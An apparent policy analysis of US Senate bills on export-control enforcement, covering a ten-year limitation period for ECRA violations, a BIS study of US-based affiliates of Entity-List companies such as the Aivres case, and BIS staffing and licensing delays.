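The two-page U.S. Senate text adds one subsection to section 1760 of ECRA, which covers violations and penalties. BIS would have to start a civil case within ten years of the violation, and a charging letter would count as the start. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to obtain an indictment or file an information (a charge made without a grand jury) within ten years of the latest date of the violation.

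The extension covers every kind of violation, including an honest mistake about goods of little military value. In criminal cases, though, it covers only offences under ECRA itself. Prosecutors often add other charges, such as smuggling and money laundering, most of which would still expire after five years.

### Where the five years come from

ECRA has no time limit of its own, so its limits come from two general federal statutes. Section 2462 of title 28 of the US Code gives the government five years to seek a civil penalty, and section 3282 of title 18 gives it five years to charge most crimes. Both apply only where Congress has not set a different period, so S. 5380 can change the limit without amending either.

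The five years start when the violation happens, even if nobody in government knows about it. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the SEC argued that the period for civil penalties in a fraud case should start when it discovers the fraud, and the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. S. 5380 keeps that starting point but lengthens the period. Congress could have started it at discovery instead. The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government, allows a suit within six years of the violation or three years after the responsible official learns of it, but no more than ten years after the violation. A similar rule would help with hidden schemes and still require the government to act quickly once it knew about one.

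BIS's regulations already treat a charging letter as the start of its proceedings, so the clause on these letters would probably matter mainly when a company refuses to pay a penalty and the government has to sue for the money. In the 1980s, two appeals courts disagreed about the deadline for such a suit, in cases about export rules against joining foreign boycotts. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in *United States v. Core Laboratories* (1985) that the government had to sue within five years of the violation, however long the agency's own proceedings had taken. The First Circuit held in *United States v. Meyer* (1987) that the five years began only when the agency imposed the penalty. Under S. 5380, a charging letter sent in time would probably make the later suit timely as well.

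The present limit can also be paused. BIS can ask a company to sign a tolling agreement, which stops the clock while the two sides investigate or negotiate, and its penalty guidelines treat signing one as a reason for leniency. In criminal cases, a court can suspend the period for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from a foreign government. The period does not run for a fugitive. But the government can seek a tolling agreement or foreign evidence only after it learns of a possible violation, so neither gives it more time to discover a hidden scheme.

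For some smugglers abroad, the bill might shorten the time allowed for bringing civil cases. The five-year limit in section 2462 applies only if the offender or the property is "found within the United States" during that time. In *SEC v. Straub* (2013), a federal judge in New York held that the period had not run for three Hungarian executives who had stayed abroad. S. 5380 has no such condition, so an offender who never enters the country could get a ten-year limit where there may now be no limit. The sponsors presumably didn't intend this, and adding a sentence to the bill could prevent it.

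### The 2024 change to sanctions law

Congress made nearly the same change to sanctions law on 24 April 2024. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained that a provision of H.R. 815, a large emergency spending bill, raised the limit from five to ten years for civil and criminal violations of two statutes. The first, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, is the basis for most US economic sanctions and for some programmes that BIS enforces. The second, the Trading with the Enemy Act, now matters mainly for Cuba. The drafters put the provision in a part of the bill about fentanyl trafficking, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles.

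That law did not change ECRA, so the government can now face two deadlines for one shipment. If a company sends a controlled chip to a buyer who is both on the Entity List and under Treasury sanctions, the Treasury has ten years to bring a civil case and BIS has five. The difference is hard to explain, since the sanctions violation is not obviously more serious or harder to detect, and the same investigators may work on both.

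### An example with dates

Suppose an exporter ships $10 million of Nvidia A100s to a Chinese buyer without a licence on 1 December 2022, in breach of the rules BIS issued that October. It then makes an identical shipment on the same date in each of the next three years. BIS usually treats each shipment as a separate violation, so each has its own deadline.

| Shipment | Last day to start a case now | Last day under S. 5380 |
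|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2022 | 1 December 2027 | 1 December 2032 |
| 1 December 2023 | 1 December 2028 | 1 December 2033 |
| 1 December 2024 | 1 December 2029 | 1 December 2034 |
| 1 December 2025 | 1 December 2030 | 1 December 2035 |

If BIS sends a charging letter on 1 June 2029, it can charge only the last two shipments under current law. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so the exporter would face at most $40 million. Under S. 5380, BIS could charge all four shipments, and the maximum penalty would be $80 million.

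Under present law, prosecutors can still charge the exporter for the later shipments. They can also cover the early ones by charging the whole scheme as a conspiracy, because the time limit for a conspiracy starts only when the conspiracy ends. The longer limit therefore matters most for schemes that stopped years before anyone noticed them, and for the size of the penalty in long-running schemes.

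### Cases that have already expired

If S. 5380 becomes law, some violations will already be more than five years old. The bill has no clause on past violations, so the courts would have to decide whether the government could prosecute them.

In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that reviving a criminal prosecution after its time limit has expired violates the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws, which punish people under rules made after the act. A 1993 California law let prosecutors charge sexual abuse of children even after the old time limit had expired, and in 1998 the state indicted Marion Stogner for acts between 1955 and 1973. The dissenters argued that Stogner's acts had been crimes all along and that the new law had not increased the punishment. The majority distinguished expired cases from those in which the old time limit was still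 running. Lower courts have generally allowed legislatures to extend the limit in those cases.

If S. 5380 became law on 1 March 2027, prosecutors could not use it to charge a crime completed before March 2022. For a crime committed after that date, they would probably have the full ten years.

Civil penalties are less certain because the ban on ex post facto laws applies to punishment. A court would have to decide whether a BIS penalty, which Congress calls civil, is punitive enough to count as punishment. But a company might not need the constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court held in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that a statute does not attach new legal consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so. Three years later, in *Hughes Aircraft v. United States ex rel. Schumer*, the Court quoted with approval a lower court's view that extending a time limit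 after it has expired creates a new legal consequence. In 2002, Congress gave investors more time to sue for securities fraud, but a federal appeals court in New York refused to revive claims that had already expired.

S. 5380 doesn't clearly say that it revives expired cases, so BIS would probably lose if it tried to revive an old civil case. Courts haven't settled whether Congress could revive one by saying so expressly. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to revive ordinary civil claims, such as debts, but a penalty paid to the government is closer to a criminal fine.

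The 2024 sanctions law had no clause on past violations either. Vinson & Elkins' *Not So Fast* predicted that the law would not revive expired claims. The Treasury took the same view that July, saying it would apply the ten-year limit to violations after 24 April 2019. BIS would probably do the same.

The October 2022 rules were the first broad controls on AI chips, so violations of those rules will not start to expire until October 2027. If the bill passes before then, the government will still be able to charge all these violations. If it passes in July 2028, for example, it will be too late to charge most violations from the first eight or nine months. Older cases about other goods are already expiring. By December 2026, BIS could no longer charge an ordinary violation from before December 2021 unless the company had signed a tolling agreement or some other exception applied.

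### Do smuggling cases take more than five years?

The senators said that Chinese technology-smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute, IANS reported. The House sponsors made a similar argument, pointing to shell companies, complex networks and long-running schemes (Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). Neither announcement gave the number of cases the government had lost because the deadline had passed.

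Six recent cases provide a partial test. Investigators seldom publish the date they first heard of a scheme, but they must have heard of it before charges were filed, so the last column shows the longest that discovery could have taken.

| Case | Conduct | How it came to light | Charge or settlement | First act to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence, chip-design software | February 2015 to April 2021 | BIS subpoena, early 2021 | Plea agreement, July 2025 | About 10 years 5 months |
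| Applied Materials, chipmaking machines | After September 2020 | Press reports of an inquiry, November 2023 | Settlement, 11 February 2026 | At most 5 years 5 months |
| Exyte, goods for a chip factory | March 2021 to March 2022 | The company's own disclosure | Settlement order, 7 January 2026 | About 4 years 10 months |
| Coastal PVA, cleaning brushes | May 2021 to May 2024 | BIS inquiry to the company | Settlement, 14 April 2026 | About 4 years 11 months |
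| Florida chip-smuggling case | From September 2023 | Federal investigation | Indictment, announced 20 November 2025 | About 2 years 2 months |
| Super Micro executives, AI servers | October 2022 at the earliest | Federal investigation | Indictment, early 2026 | At most 3 years 5 months |

Cadence, a California maker of chip-design software, is the best example for the sponsors. It had been selling to a Chinese military university on the Entity List for about six years when BIS subpoenaed it. More than four years later, the company agreed to plead guilty and pay over $140 million. But the case also shows that prosecutors can sometimes charge conduct more than five years old under the present limit. They charged a conspiracy that lasted until April 2021, so in July 2025 they were still within five years of its end.

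The AI-chip prosecutions moved much faster. The Justice Department announced the Florida indictment a little over two years after the alleged scheme began, and House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025) welcomed it the same day. BIS calls the Super Micro indictment, which involves billions of dollars' worth of servers, the largest semiconductor-smuggling case ever. In a third case, prosecutors announced charges on 25 March 2026 against two Americans and a Chinese national over an alleged plot to send 600 Nvidia chips to China, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The defendants in these cases may not have been convicted, and the dates come from the government's allegations.

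We can't tell from these prosecutions whether chip smuggling often takes more than five years to uncover, because the rules were less than five years old when prosecutors brought the charges. Cases that take that long, if there are any, will start to appear after October 2027.

The corporate settlements are more informative because BIS reached two of them shortly before the five-year limit. In the case against Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, outside distributors began making the unlicensed transfers in March 2021, according to The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*. BIS issued its order two months before the limit on those transfers. Coastal PVA, a small California manufacturer, began its brush sales in May 2021, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations*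 (2026). BIS settled that case about a month before the limit. Tolling agreements may have given BIS more time than the dates suggest.

Settlements this close to the deadline could mean that BIS needs more time. They could also mean that BIS and the companies take whatever time the limit allows, in which case cases might take nine years under a ten-year limit. Exyte had disclosed its own violations, and BIS had identified Coastal by the time it sent an inquiry, so neither case seems to have involved a smuggling ring that took years to find. Part of the delay may come from BIS's small staff, which a longer limit wouldn't change.

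BIS can also work quickly in a large case. In August 2020, the American hard-drive maker Seagate began selling drives to Huawei in breach of the rules. Two years and eight months later, in April 2023, it agreed to pay $300 million, the largest stand-alone penalty in BIS's history. The violation was easy to detect because Seagate had kept selling after its competitors stopped.

A more basic problem with all of these cases as evidence is that they are the ones the government managed to bring. If BIS discovers a scheme after six years and drops the case, there is no indictment or settlement to count. The sponsors may well be right that this happens often, but only BIS and the Justice Department have the records to show it. Congress could get much better evidence before voting by asking them how many investigations they closed in the past five years because time had run out.

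### Honest mistakes and long exposure

The bill's civil limit would apply to companies that misunderstood the rules as well as to the smugglers its sponsors talk about. Several of the recent settlements involved such companies. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export-control risks, reports that Coastal had no written compliance procedures and that one of its senior executives didn't know it needed a licence to sell the brushes to two branches of SMIC. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary didn't realise that American rules could apply to goods moved within China.

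Applied Materials had more reason to know the law, because BIS told it in September 2020 that it needed a licence to send certain items to SMIC. The company worried that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year of business at risk, so it did part of the assembly in the United States and finished the machines in South Korea. It wrongly concluded that the work in South Korea took the machines outside the EAR. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) describes the penalty as one of BIS's largest.

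BIS doesn't have to prove intent in a civil case, so a company could face a penalty nine years after an employee misread a rule. BIS's total penalties also grew from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Torres Trade Law. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the government has slowed its training and outreach for exporters at the same time. An exporter might fairly object to being liable for twice as long while getting less help to comply.

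Congress could meet that objection by giving prosecutors ten years for wilful violations and leaving civil cases at five. But BIS could then bring no civil case after five years against a smuggler whose intent was obvious to investigators but hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt. As a middle course, Congress could extend the civil limit only when the company had concealed what it did.

Supporters can also argue that the longer limit would encourage companies to disclose violations. Under present law, a company that finds a four-year-old violation may be tempted to keep quiet for another year, until the limit expires. Under S. 5380 it would have to keep quiet for six years, and former employees or business partners might report it first, especially if Congress also created rewards for whistleblowers. The effect would depend on how well BIS treats companies that come forward. BIS fined Exyte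 $1.5 million even though the company had disclosed the violations and cooperated, and unaffiliated distributors had made the transfers, as Arnold & Porter (2026) pointed out.

### Records, old evidence and company purchases

Exporters must currently keep their records for five years. The rule covers about 100,000 businesses and takes them no more than a minute per record, according to PolicyRisk's digest of federal notices, *Female Inmate Banned from Exports Over Smuggling Conviction*. S. 5380 doesn't change the rule, but BIS could. The Treasury doubled its own record-keeping requirement to ten years in March 2025, after the sanctions law changed.

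Even if BIS did not change its recordkeeping rule, a careful company would keep its records longer. Otherwise it could receive a charging letter in the eighth year and have no paperwork to show that it had checked the customer. Storage is cheap for most firms, and many already keep ten years of records because of sanctions law. Keeping records longer would be harder for companies that have changed computer systems or closed an office, and for small exporters who deal in ordinary goods and have never had to think about sanctions.

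The traditional reason for a statute of limitations is that evidence gets worse with age. Even if a company keeps its records, the salesperson who knew why a shipment went to a particular distributor may have left, and those who stayed may not remember. The government has to prove its case, so missing evidence hurts it too, especially in criminal prosecutions, where it must show what someone intended. It hurts the government less in civil cases, because shipping records may be enough to prove the violation, while the company needs witnesses to explain why it deserves a smaller penalty.

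The longer period would also affect companies that buy other companies, because a buyer can inherit responsibility for past violations. In 2002, the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich paid a $1.76 million penalty over exports by a business it had acquired, including some from before the purchase. Buyers therefore check a target's export history, and a buyer in 2033 would have to go back to 2023 instead of 2028. If the records were poor, the buyer might pay less or require the sellers to cover any penalty. Large buyers already look back ten years for sanctions violations, so the extra cost would fall mainly on purchases of firms that export controlled goods but do little business with sanctioned countries.

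These drawbacks seem modest only if BIS uses the extra time sparingly, and nothing in the bill requires it to. Later penalties also do less good. A penalty in 2032 for an A100 sold in 2022 would do nothing to slow Chinese AI. It might still deter future exporters, but a high chance of being caught soon tends to deter people more than a small chance of being caught eventually. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) told Congress in February that fines were too low to deter violators, a problem that S. 5380 leaves to other bills.

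### The House bill

Representatives Ryan Mackenzie, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House bill, *H.R. 8202* (2026), on 6 April, four months before the Senate bill. The new subsection is identical in both bills, so the House text also lacks a clause on past violations and would have the same effect on offenders abroad. If both chambers passed it, they would have no differences to reconcile.

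The measure has met no recorded opposition so far. FDD Action (2026) endorsed it along with 14 other export-control bills, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June, Mackenzie offered the same text in the House as an amendment to the NDAA. It probably did not reach a vote there, since the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, an alphabetical list of the floor amendments, has no entry for Mackenzie.

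## The ADVERSARIES Act: US-based affiliates of blacklisted companies

Extra time to bring cases helps only when a sale was illegal. A company incorporated in California can generally buy advanced chips from an American supplier without a licence, even if its Chinese owner is on the Entity List and could not get the same chips shipped to China. S. 5381 would require BIS to find out how common such purchases are and how much they weaken the controls.

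### How a US subsidiary can buy what its parent can't

Suppose a blacklisted Chinese server maker wants 1,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If it orders them for delivery to Shenzhen, the seller needs an export licence, which BIS would refuse. If its California subsidiary orders them for delivery to a warehouse in San Jose, the seller needs no licence, because the rules cover exports and transfers abroad, not sales from one California company to another.

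BIS can't put the subsidiary on the Entity List, because ECRA lets it list only "foreign persons", and a company incorporated in the United States is not one, whoever owns it. *Support the ADVERSARIES Act*, a one-page summary by Representative Max Miller (R-Ohio) and three colleagues, calls this a loophole that has helped China get around the controls.

The subsidiary still has to obey the export rules, so it can't send the chips to its parent in China without a licence. But it could keep them in an American data centre and let the parent's engineers use them over the internet. It could also export them to a third country. Until November 2026, exports of AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no licence unless the buyer had a Chinese parent.

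Existing rules close part of the gap. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An American supplier might need a licence before giving chip designs to a Chinese engineer at the subsidiary, unless the engineer is a permanent US resident. But the rule doesn't cover hardware, so the same engineer could install and run finished Nvidia servers without anyone needing a licence.

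The EAR also forbid anyone to sell an item knowing that an illegal export will follow. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that it will, and BIS can infer knowledge when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. If Nvidia knew that the subsidiary planned to smuggle the servers to Shenzhen, the sale in San Jose would itself be a violation. It is much harder to bring a case against a seller who heard a plausible story about customers in Malaysia.

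US law also bars companies anywhere in the world from buying restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted company, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). To use that rule, the government must show that the subsidiary was buying for its parent and not for its own business. That may be difficult when the two companies serve the same customers.

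### The Aivres case

The best-known example is Aivres Systems, which came to wide attention a month after the senators introduced the bill. It was formerly called Inspur Systems and was a California subsidiary of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker. BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023. By August, an Inspur company's accounts listed the subsidiary as Aivres, though its offices and staff were the same. The Inspur company's next annual report, in April 2024, didn't mention the subsidiary. According to Fidelity's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, BIS listed six more Inspur companies in March 2025, five in China and one in Taiwan. Aivres was not among them.

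On 6 September 2026 the New York Times reported that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips. An Nvidia spokesman replied that the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to follow the export rules.

Summaries of the investigation differ on where the computers ended up. Asia Times writes that they served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, which suggests that those companies rented them in Southeast Asia. IANS writes that they went on to China. Renting them was probably legal at the time, but sending them to China without a licence was not. Both accounts may be true, since the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that some Aivres servers reached China. Federal officials have begun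 looking into Aivres's business.

However, S. 5381 might not require BIS to cover Aivres, the company that best illustrates the problem. The bill counts a company as an affiliate only if listed owners hold at least half of it, and the Wall Street Journal put Inspur's stake in Aivres at 33 percent. Some Chinese commentators say, without citing any announcement, that a state-owned group called China Greatwall now controls Aivres, and China Greatwall isn't on the Entity List.

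The bill could miss other companies whose owners are not on a list. In late November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that the two companies had Chinese owners. S. 5381 would cover them only if those owners are on the Entity List or the Military End User List, and most Chinese companies are on neither. Commerce's November 2026 chip rule avoids this problem because, as Morrison Foerster explains, it is based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

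### The six questions

If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the 90 days for completing the review would end on 1 April, and Congress would get the results by 1 May at the latest. The U.S. Senate text requires BIS to answer six questions:

1. Can US-based affiliates of companies on either list acquire items that export controls keep from their ultimate parents?
2. If so, how much are they acquiring, and how does that affect the controls?
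3. What risks does information and communications technology under foreign adversaries' control pose to national security or to the controls?
4. Do any particular sectors of that technology pose undue risk, for example by undermining the controls?
5. What does BIS intend to do about these threats within the next year?
6. What changes to US law would help?

BIS could answer the first question quickly, because the answer follows from the law and is almost certainly yes. The second is much harder. Exporters file records of what they send abroad, but no one has to tell BIS when one American company sells a server to another. BIS can't rely on a federal register of owners either, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting who owns them. BIS would probably have to get customer lists from Nvidia, AMD and the main server makers and then trace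 the owners company by company. It has the legal power to demand records, but 90 days is a short time to do all this.

The bill gives the job to BIS's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services, which normally deals with foreign technology coming into the United States. It can ban foreign adversaries' products from the American market, and has used that power against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and Chinese internet-connected cars. The office's usual work explains the third and fourth questions, which have little to do with who buys American chips.

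The two subjects overlap in some companies. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of security cameras, has been on the Entity List since 2019 and sells in the United States through a California subsidiary. The office would have to consider both what the subsidiary can buy and whether the cameras are a risk. But the bill does not require it to consult the BIS officials who license exports or investigate smuggling, and those officials know the most about chips.

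The results would go to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. S. 5381 doesn't require a public version, so outside researchers might never see how many chips the affiliates had bought. It also provides no extra money.

### Who counts as an affiliate

The bill adds up the stakes of all listed owners. If two listed parents own 30 and 25 percent of a California company, their combined stake is 55 percent, so the company is an affiliate even though neither parent has a majority.

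| Who owns the US company | Listed share | Affiliate under S. 5381? |
|---|---|---|
| One listed company with 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Two listed companies with 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes |
| Two listed companies with 35% and 15% | 50% | Yes |
| One listed company with 49% | 49% | No |
| One listed company with 33%, as reported for Aivres | 33% | No |
| A holding company with 60%, itself 60% owned by a listed company | 60% or 36% | Depends on the method |

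The last case is unclear because the bill doesn't explain how to count indirect ownership. Multiplying the two stakes gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, which is too low. But BIS could treat the holding company as listed because a listed company owns most of it, and then count its whole 60 percent.

BIS used the second method in its 2025 rule on foreign affiliates. In that rule's example, listed companies own 50 percent of Company C, which owns 50 percent of Company D. The rule covers Company D too, although multiplying the two stakes gives the listed companies only 25 percent of it. BIS would presumably use the same method in the review.

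The test does not cover control. A listed company could own 40 percent of a US firm, choose its directors and supply most of its business without making it an affiliate. A listed parent could also sell a few percent of its stake in a US firm to a friendly investor and fall below the ownership threshold. Congress could cover both cases by adding companies that a listed firm controls, though BIS would then need evidence about contracts and board seats as well as shareholdings.

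### Miller's House bill

Miller introduced H.R. 6331 in December 2025 under the same name, but the original text would have changed the law immediately. It rewrote ECRA's definition of "foreign person" to include every company on the Entity List, the Military End User List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The new definition also covered their subsidiaries and affiliates "wherever located", if the listed companies owned at least half. BIS could then have put a California subsidiary on the Entity List.

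The new definition would also have widened the deemed-export rule. ECRA treats releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, so giving controlled chip designs to the subsidiary would have counted as an export, even if all its engineers were Americans.

ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's user or use within a foreign country. Miller's text also removed the word "foreign", so the definition would seem to include transfers within the United States, and BIS could have required a licence for the San Jose sale. But the change was not limited to affiliates of listed companies, so BIS might have claimed power over any sale of a controlled item between two American companies.

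Even under this version, a seller would not have needed a licence to supply hardware to the subsidiaries unless BIS listed them or wrote a new rule.

On 22 April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced the original text with a substitute by Miller and approved the bill by 44 votes to 0. The substitute appears to have turned the bill into a study, since FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) described it as one the day before the vote. In June, Miller offered a study as an amendment to the NDAA. The amendment, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, closely matches the Senate bill, and both texts mistakenly call the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs the Committee on "Banking, House, and Urban Affairs".

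One useful difference is that the Senate text requires BIS to establish the extent of the affiliates' purchases as well as assess how those purchases affect the controls. Miller's amendment would require only the assessment, which would be mostly guesswork without that information.

The change to a study also narrowed the list of parent companies. According to Lowe's paper for the Silverado Policy Accelerator, *The “China Threat” Lists Hadn’t Been Talking*, neither the Senate bill nor Miller's amendment mentions the Pentagon's list, which includes Alibaba, Tencent, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. BIS would have to review these companies' American subsidiaries only if the parents are also on one of BIS's own two lists.

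### What studying first gains and costs

A study might show that the original House bill had the wrong target. If Inspur owns only 33 percent of Aivres, the bill's new definition of "foreign person" would not have covered Aivres, and BIS still could not have put it on the Entity List. If the study found many companies with foreign ownership just below 50 percent, Congress would have a reason to use a different test.

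It would also give Congress time to limit the side effects. An Entity List licence requirement usually covers everything subject to the EAR, which includes almost every product in the United States. If BIS listed Hikvision's California subsidiary on those terms and could control domestic sales, an American shop might need a licence to sell it office chairs. A rule limited to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would avoid this.

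American companies also have constitutional rights that many foreign ones can't claim. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Delaware company with Chinese owners had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence before the president ordered it to sell its wind-farm projects in Oregon. BIS normally adds foreign companies to the Entity List without warning, but it might have to give a US subsidiary notice and a hearing first, which would give the subsidiary time to stock up on chips.

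The main drawback is delay. Aivres's reported exports averaged about $240 million a month, so at that rate it would export roughly another $1 billion during the 120 days the bill allows for the review and report, though the November chip rule has probably lowered the real figure. If the review showed that BIS lacked the power to act, Congress would have to pass another law, which could easily take more than a year.

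BIS might also do little with the findings. It must describe the steps it "intends" to take, and it could truthfully say it intends none. The bill could have required BIS to propose a rule by a set deadline only if the review found substantial purchases. That would have kept most of the benefits of studying first without leaving the next step entirely to BIS.

### The rule for foreign affiliates

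BIS has already tried to close a similar gap abroad. Before September 2025, a listing covered a company and its branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore keep buying American goods through a new subsidiary until BIS found and listed that too. BIS complained in its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) that it had to keep publishing rules to add such companies one at a time.

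The new rule, which covered both BIS lists, took effect on 29 September 2025. It automatically extended the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. The Treasury has long used the same 50 percent test for financial sanctions. BIS also warned exporters to look more closely at customers that had a large listed minority owner or shared directors with a listed company.

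The rule covered only foreign affiliates, so it would not have stopped a sale to a subsidiary in California. S. 5381 would start to address that gap with a study, but it would not restrict such sales.

The rule was in force for six weeks. Ten days after it began, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed that each government would suspend its new controls for a year. BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025.

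That suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. A few days before, BIS extended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. China soon extended two of its own suspensions by two months, one of export controls on 16 American entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026) and one of measures against 11 more (Global Times, *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*, 2026). Both Chinese announcements cited trade talks held in New York and Washington in September.

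As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is suspended and will take effect again in January unless BIS renews the suspension. During the suspension, a listed company's separate foreign subsidiary can again buy many goods that its parent can't. The subsidiary is still subject to controls that apply to a whole country, or to AI chips for companies with Chinese parents.

The suspension strengthens the case for putting such rules in a statute. FDD Action argues that controls based only on executive action are open to bargaining, and that Beijing can treat every summit as a chance to undo them. Miller's original definition of "foreign person" would have been harder for the president to trade away, but he could still have told BIS not to use it, since the definition authorized BIS to act but did not require it to.

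### What exporters object to

The main complaint about the affiliates rule is the work of tracing owners. An exporter used to be able to check a customer's name against a list. Under the rule, it must find out who owns the customer, who owns those owners, and whether the stakes held by listed companies add up to half. If it knows that a listed company owns part of the customer but doesn't know how much, it must find out, apply for a licence or use an exemption.

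BIS replied that exporters should already be doing this because of the Treasury's rule, and that commercial services sell the ownership data. This is a fair answer for a bank or a large chipmaker, though less convincing for a small manufacturer whose customers were unlikely to appear on the Treasury's sanctions list but may well be subsidiaries of a big Chinese industrial group on the Entity List. BIS also acknowledged that its public screening list would no longer be complete and that information about private companies can be hard to get.

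When several listed companies own a customer, the strictest owner's restrictions apply, even if that owner's stake is small. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm, points out that once listed companies together own 50 percent of a customer, even a negligible stake held by certain Huawei companies could bring foreign-made goods under US licensing rules. For example, if one listed company owned 49 percent of a factory and Huawei owned 1 percent, Huawei's restrictions would apply to the whole factory. BIS can exempt individual affiliates, and expected about 35 exemption requests a year.

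BIS expected the changes for its two lists to bring only about 205 more licence applications a year, which seems low for a rule that could affect thousands of companies. BIS may have assumed that most exporters would drop a doubtful customer instead of applying. If so, the number of applications would be a poor measure of how much business they would lose.

Lowe sees merit on both sides. The ownership test adapts when a listed company creates a new subsidiary, and it makes exporters ask customers for information the government may not have. But it lacks the main advantage of a published list, which is that everyone knows whom to avoid.

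Extending the test to sales inside the United States would cover sellers that have never exported anything and have no one on staff who knows the EAR. A distributor in Ohio would have to investigate who owns a customer in California before selling it a server. Congress could reduce that burden by covering only advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, which far fewer companies sell. The review itself would cost most businesses nothing, although BIS might ask some chip and server makers for records.

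FDD's *Adversary Supply Chains Targeted in Major Update to U.S. Export Controls* (2025) supported the affiliates rule, arguing that listed firms had routinely used unlisted subsidiaries to get American technology. It urged allied governments to adopt the same test, which would make it harder for Chinese buyers to switch to European or Japanese suppliers. But it warned that the rule would require many more staff for investigations, enforcement and help for exporters, and called on the administration to lift its hiring freeze at BIS.

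## The BIS STRENGTH Act: hiring outside experts

BIS had lost about a fifth of its staff by the time Husted and Warner introduced their bills. S. 5379 is the only one of the four that would give the bureau more people. The bill would let the under secretary who runs BIS hire up to 25 outside experts at a time, at higher pay than most civil servants get and without the usual competition for government jobs.

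### A small bureau with a growing workload

Between 2013 and 2024, BIS's budget roughly doubled, to $191 million, and its funded posts rose from 403 to 585. More than half of the new posts went to the office that deals with foreign communications technology. Export Administration, the division that writes the rules and processes licences, had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024. But *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the number of licence applications BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023.

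The enforcement division grew from 171 posts to 247. Even so, each agent had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*.

By April 2026, BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19 percent, according to a Bloomberg investigation that TTNews ran as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The investigation found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's staff had left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of semiconductor licences. Ten of the division's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with BIS's operations responded that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs, and that BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July.

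About half of the roughly 85 people in the communications technology office had also left. The ADVERSARIES Act would give that office 90 days to trace the chip purchases of blacklisted companies' American affiliates, and BIS has not asked for more money for it.

BIS has separately requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for 2027, compared with a 2026 budget of $235 million, according to Torres Trade Law. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the money would raise the number of enforcement posts from 299 to 669 and the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65. He said BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin".

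Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties in 2025 exceeded its whole 2026 budget, but BIS doesn't keep the money. Congress may not be persuaded, since BIS asked for $112 million more in 2026 than its 2024 budget and got only $44 million more.

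### Why licences take longer

The average time BIS took to process a licence application rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 days in 2025. It also processed about 20 percent fewer applications, according to the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies that do business in China. In the council's survey, 30 percent of respondents thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 percent for other export-control agencies.

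Chip companies seem to wait longer than the average. The Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that its members' licences for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. In a later survey by the think tank CSIS, more than half of chip industry respondents reported average waits of over 180 days, twice the legal limit of 90.

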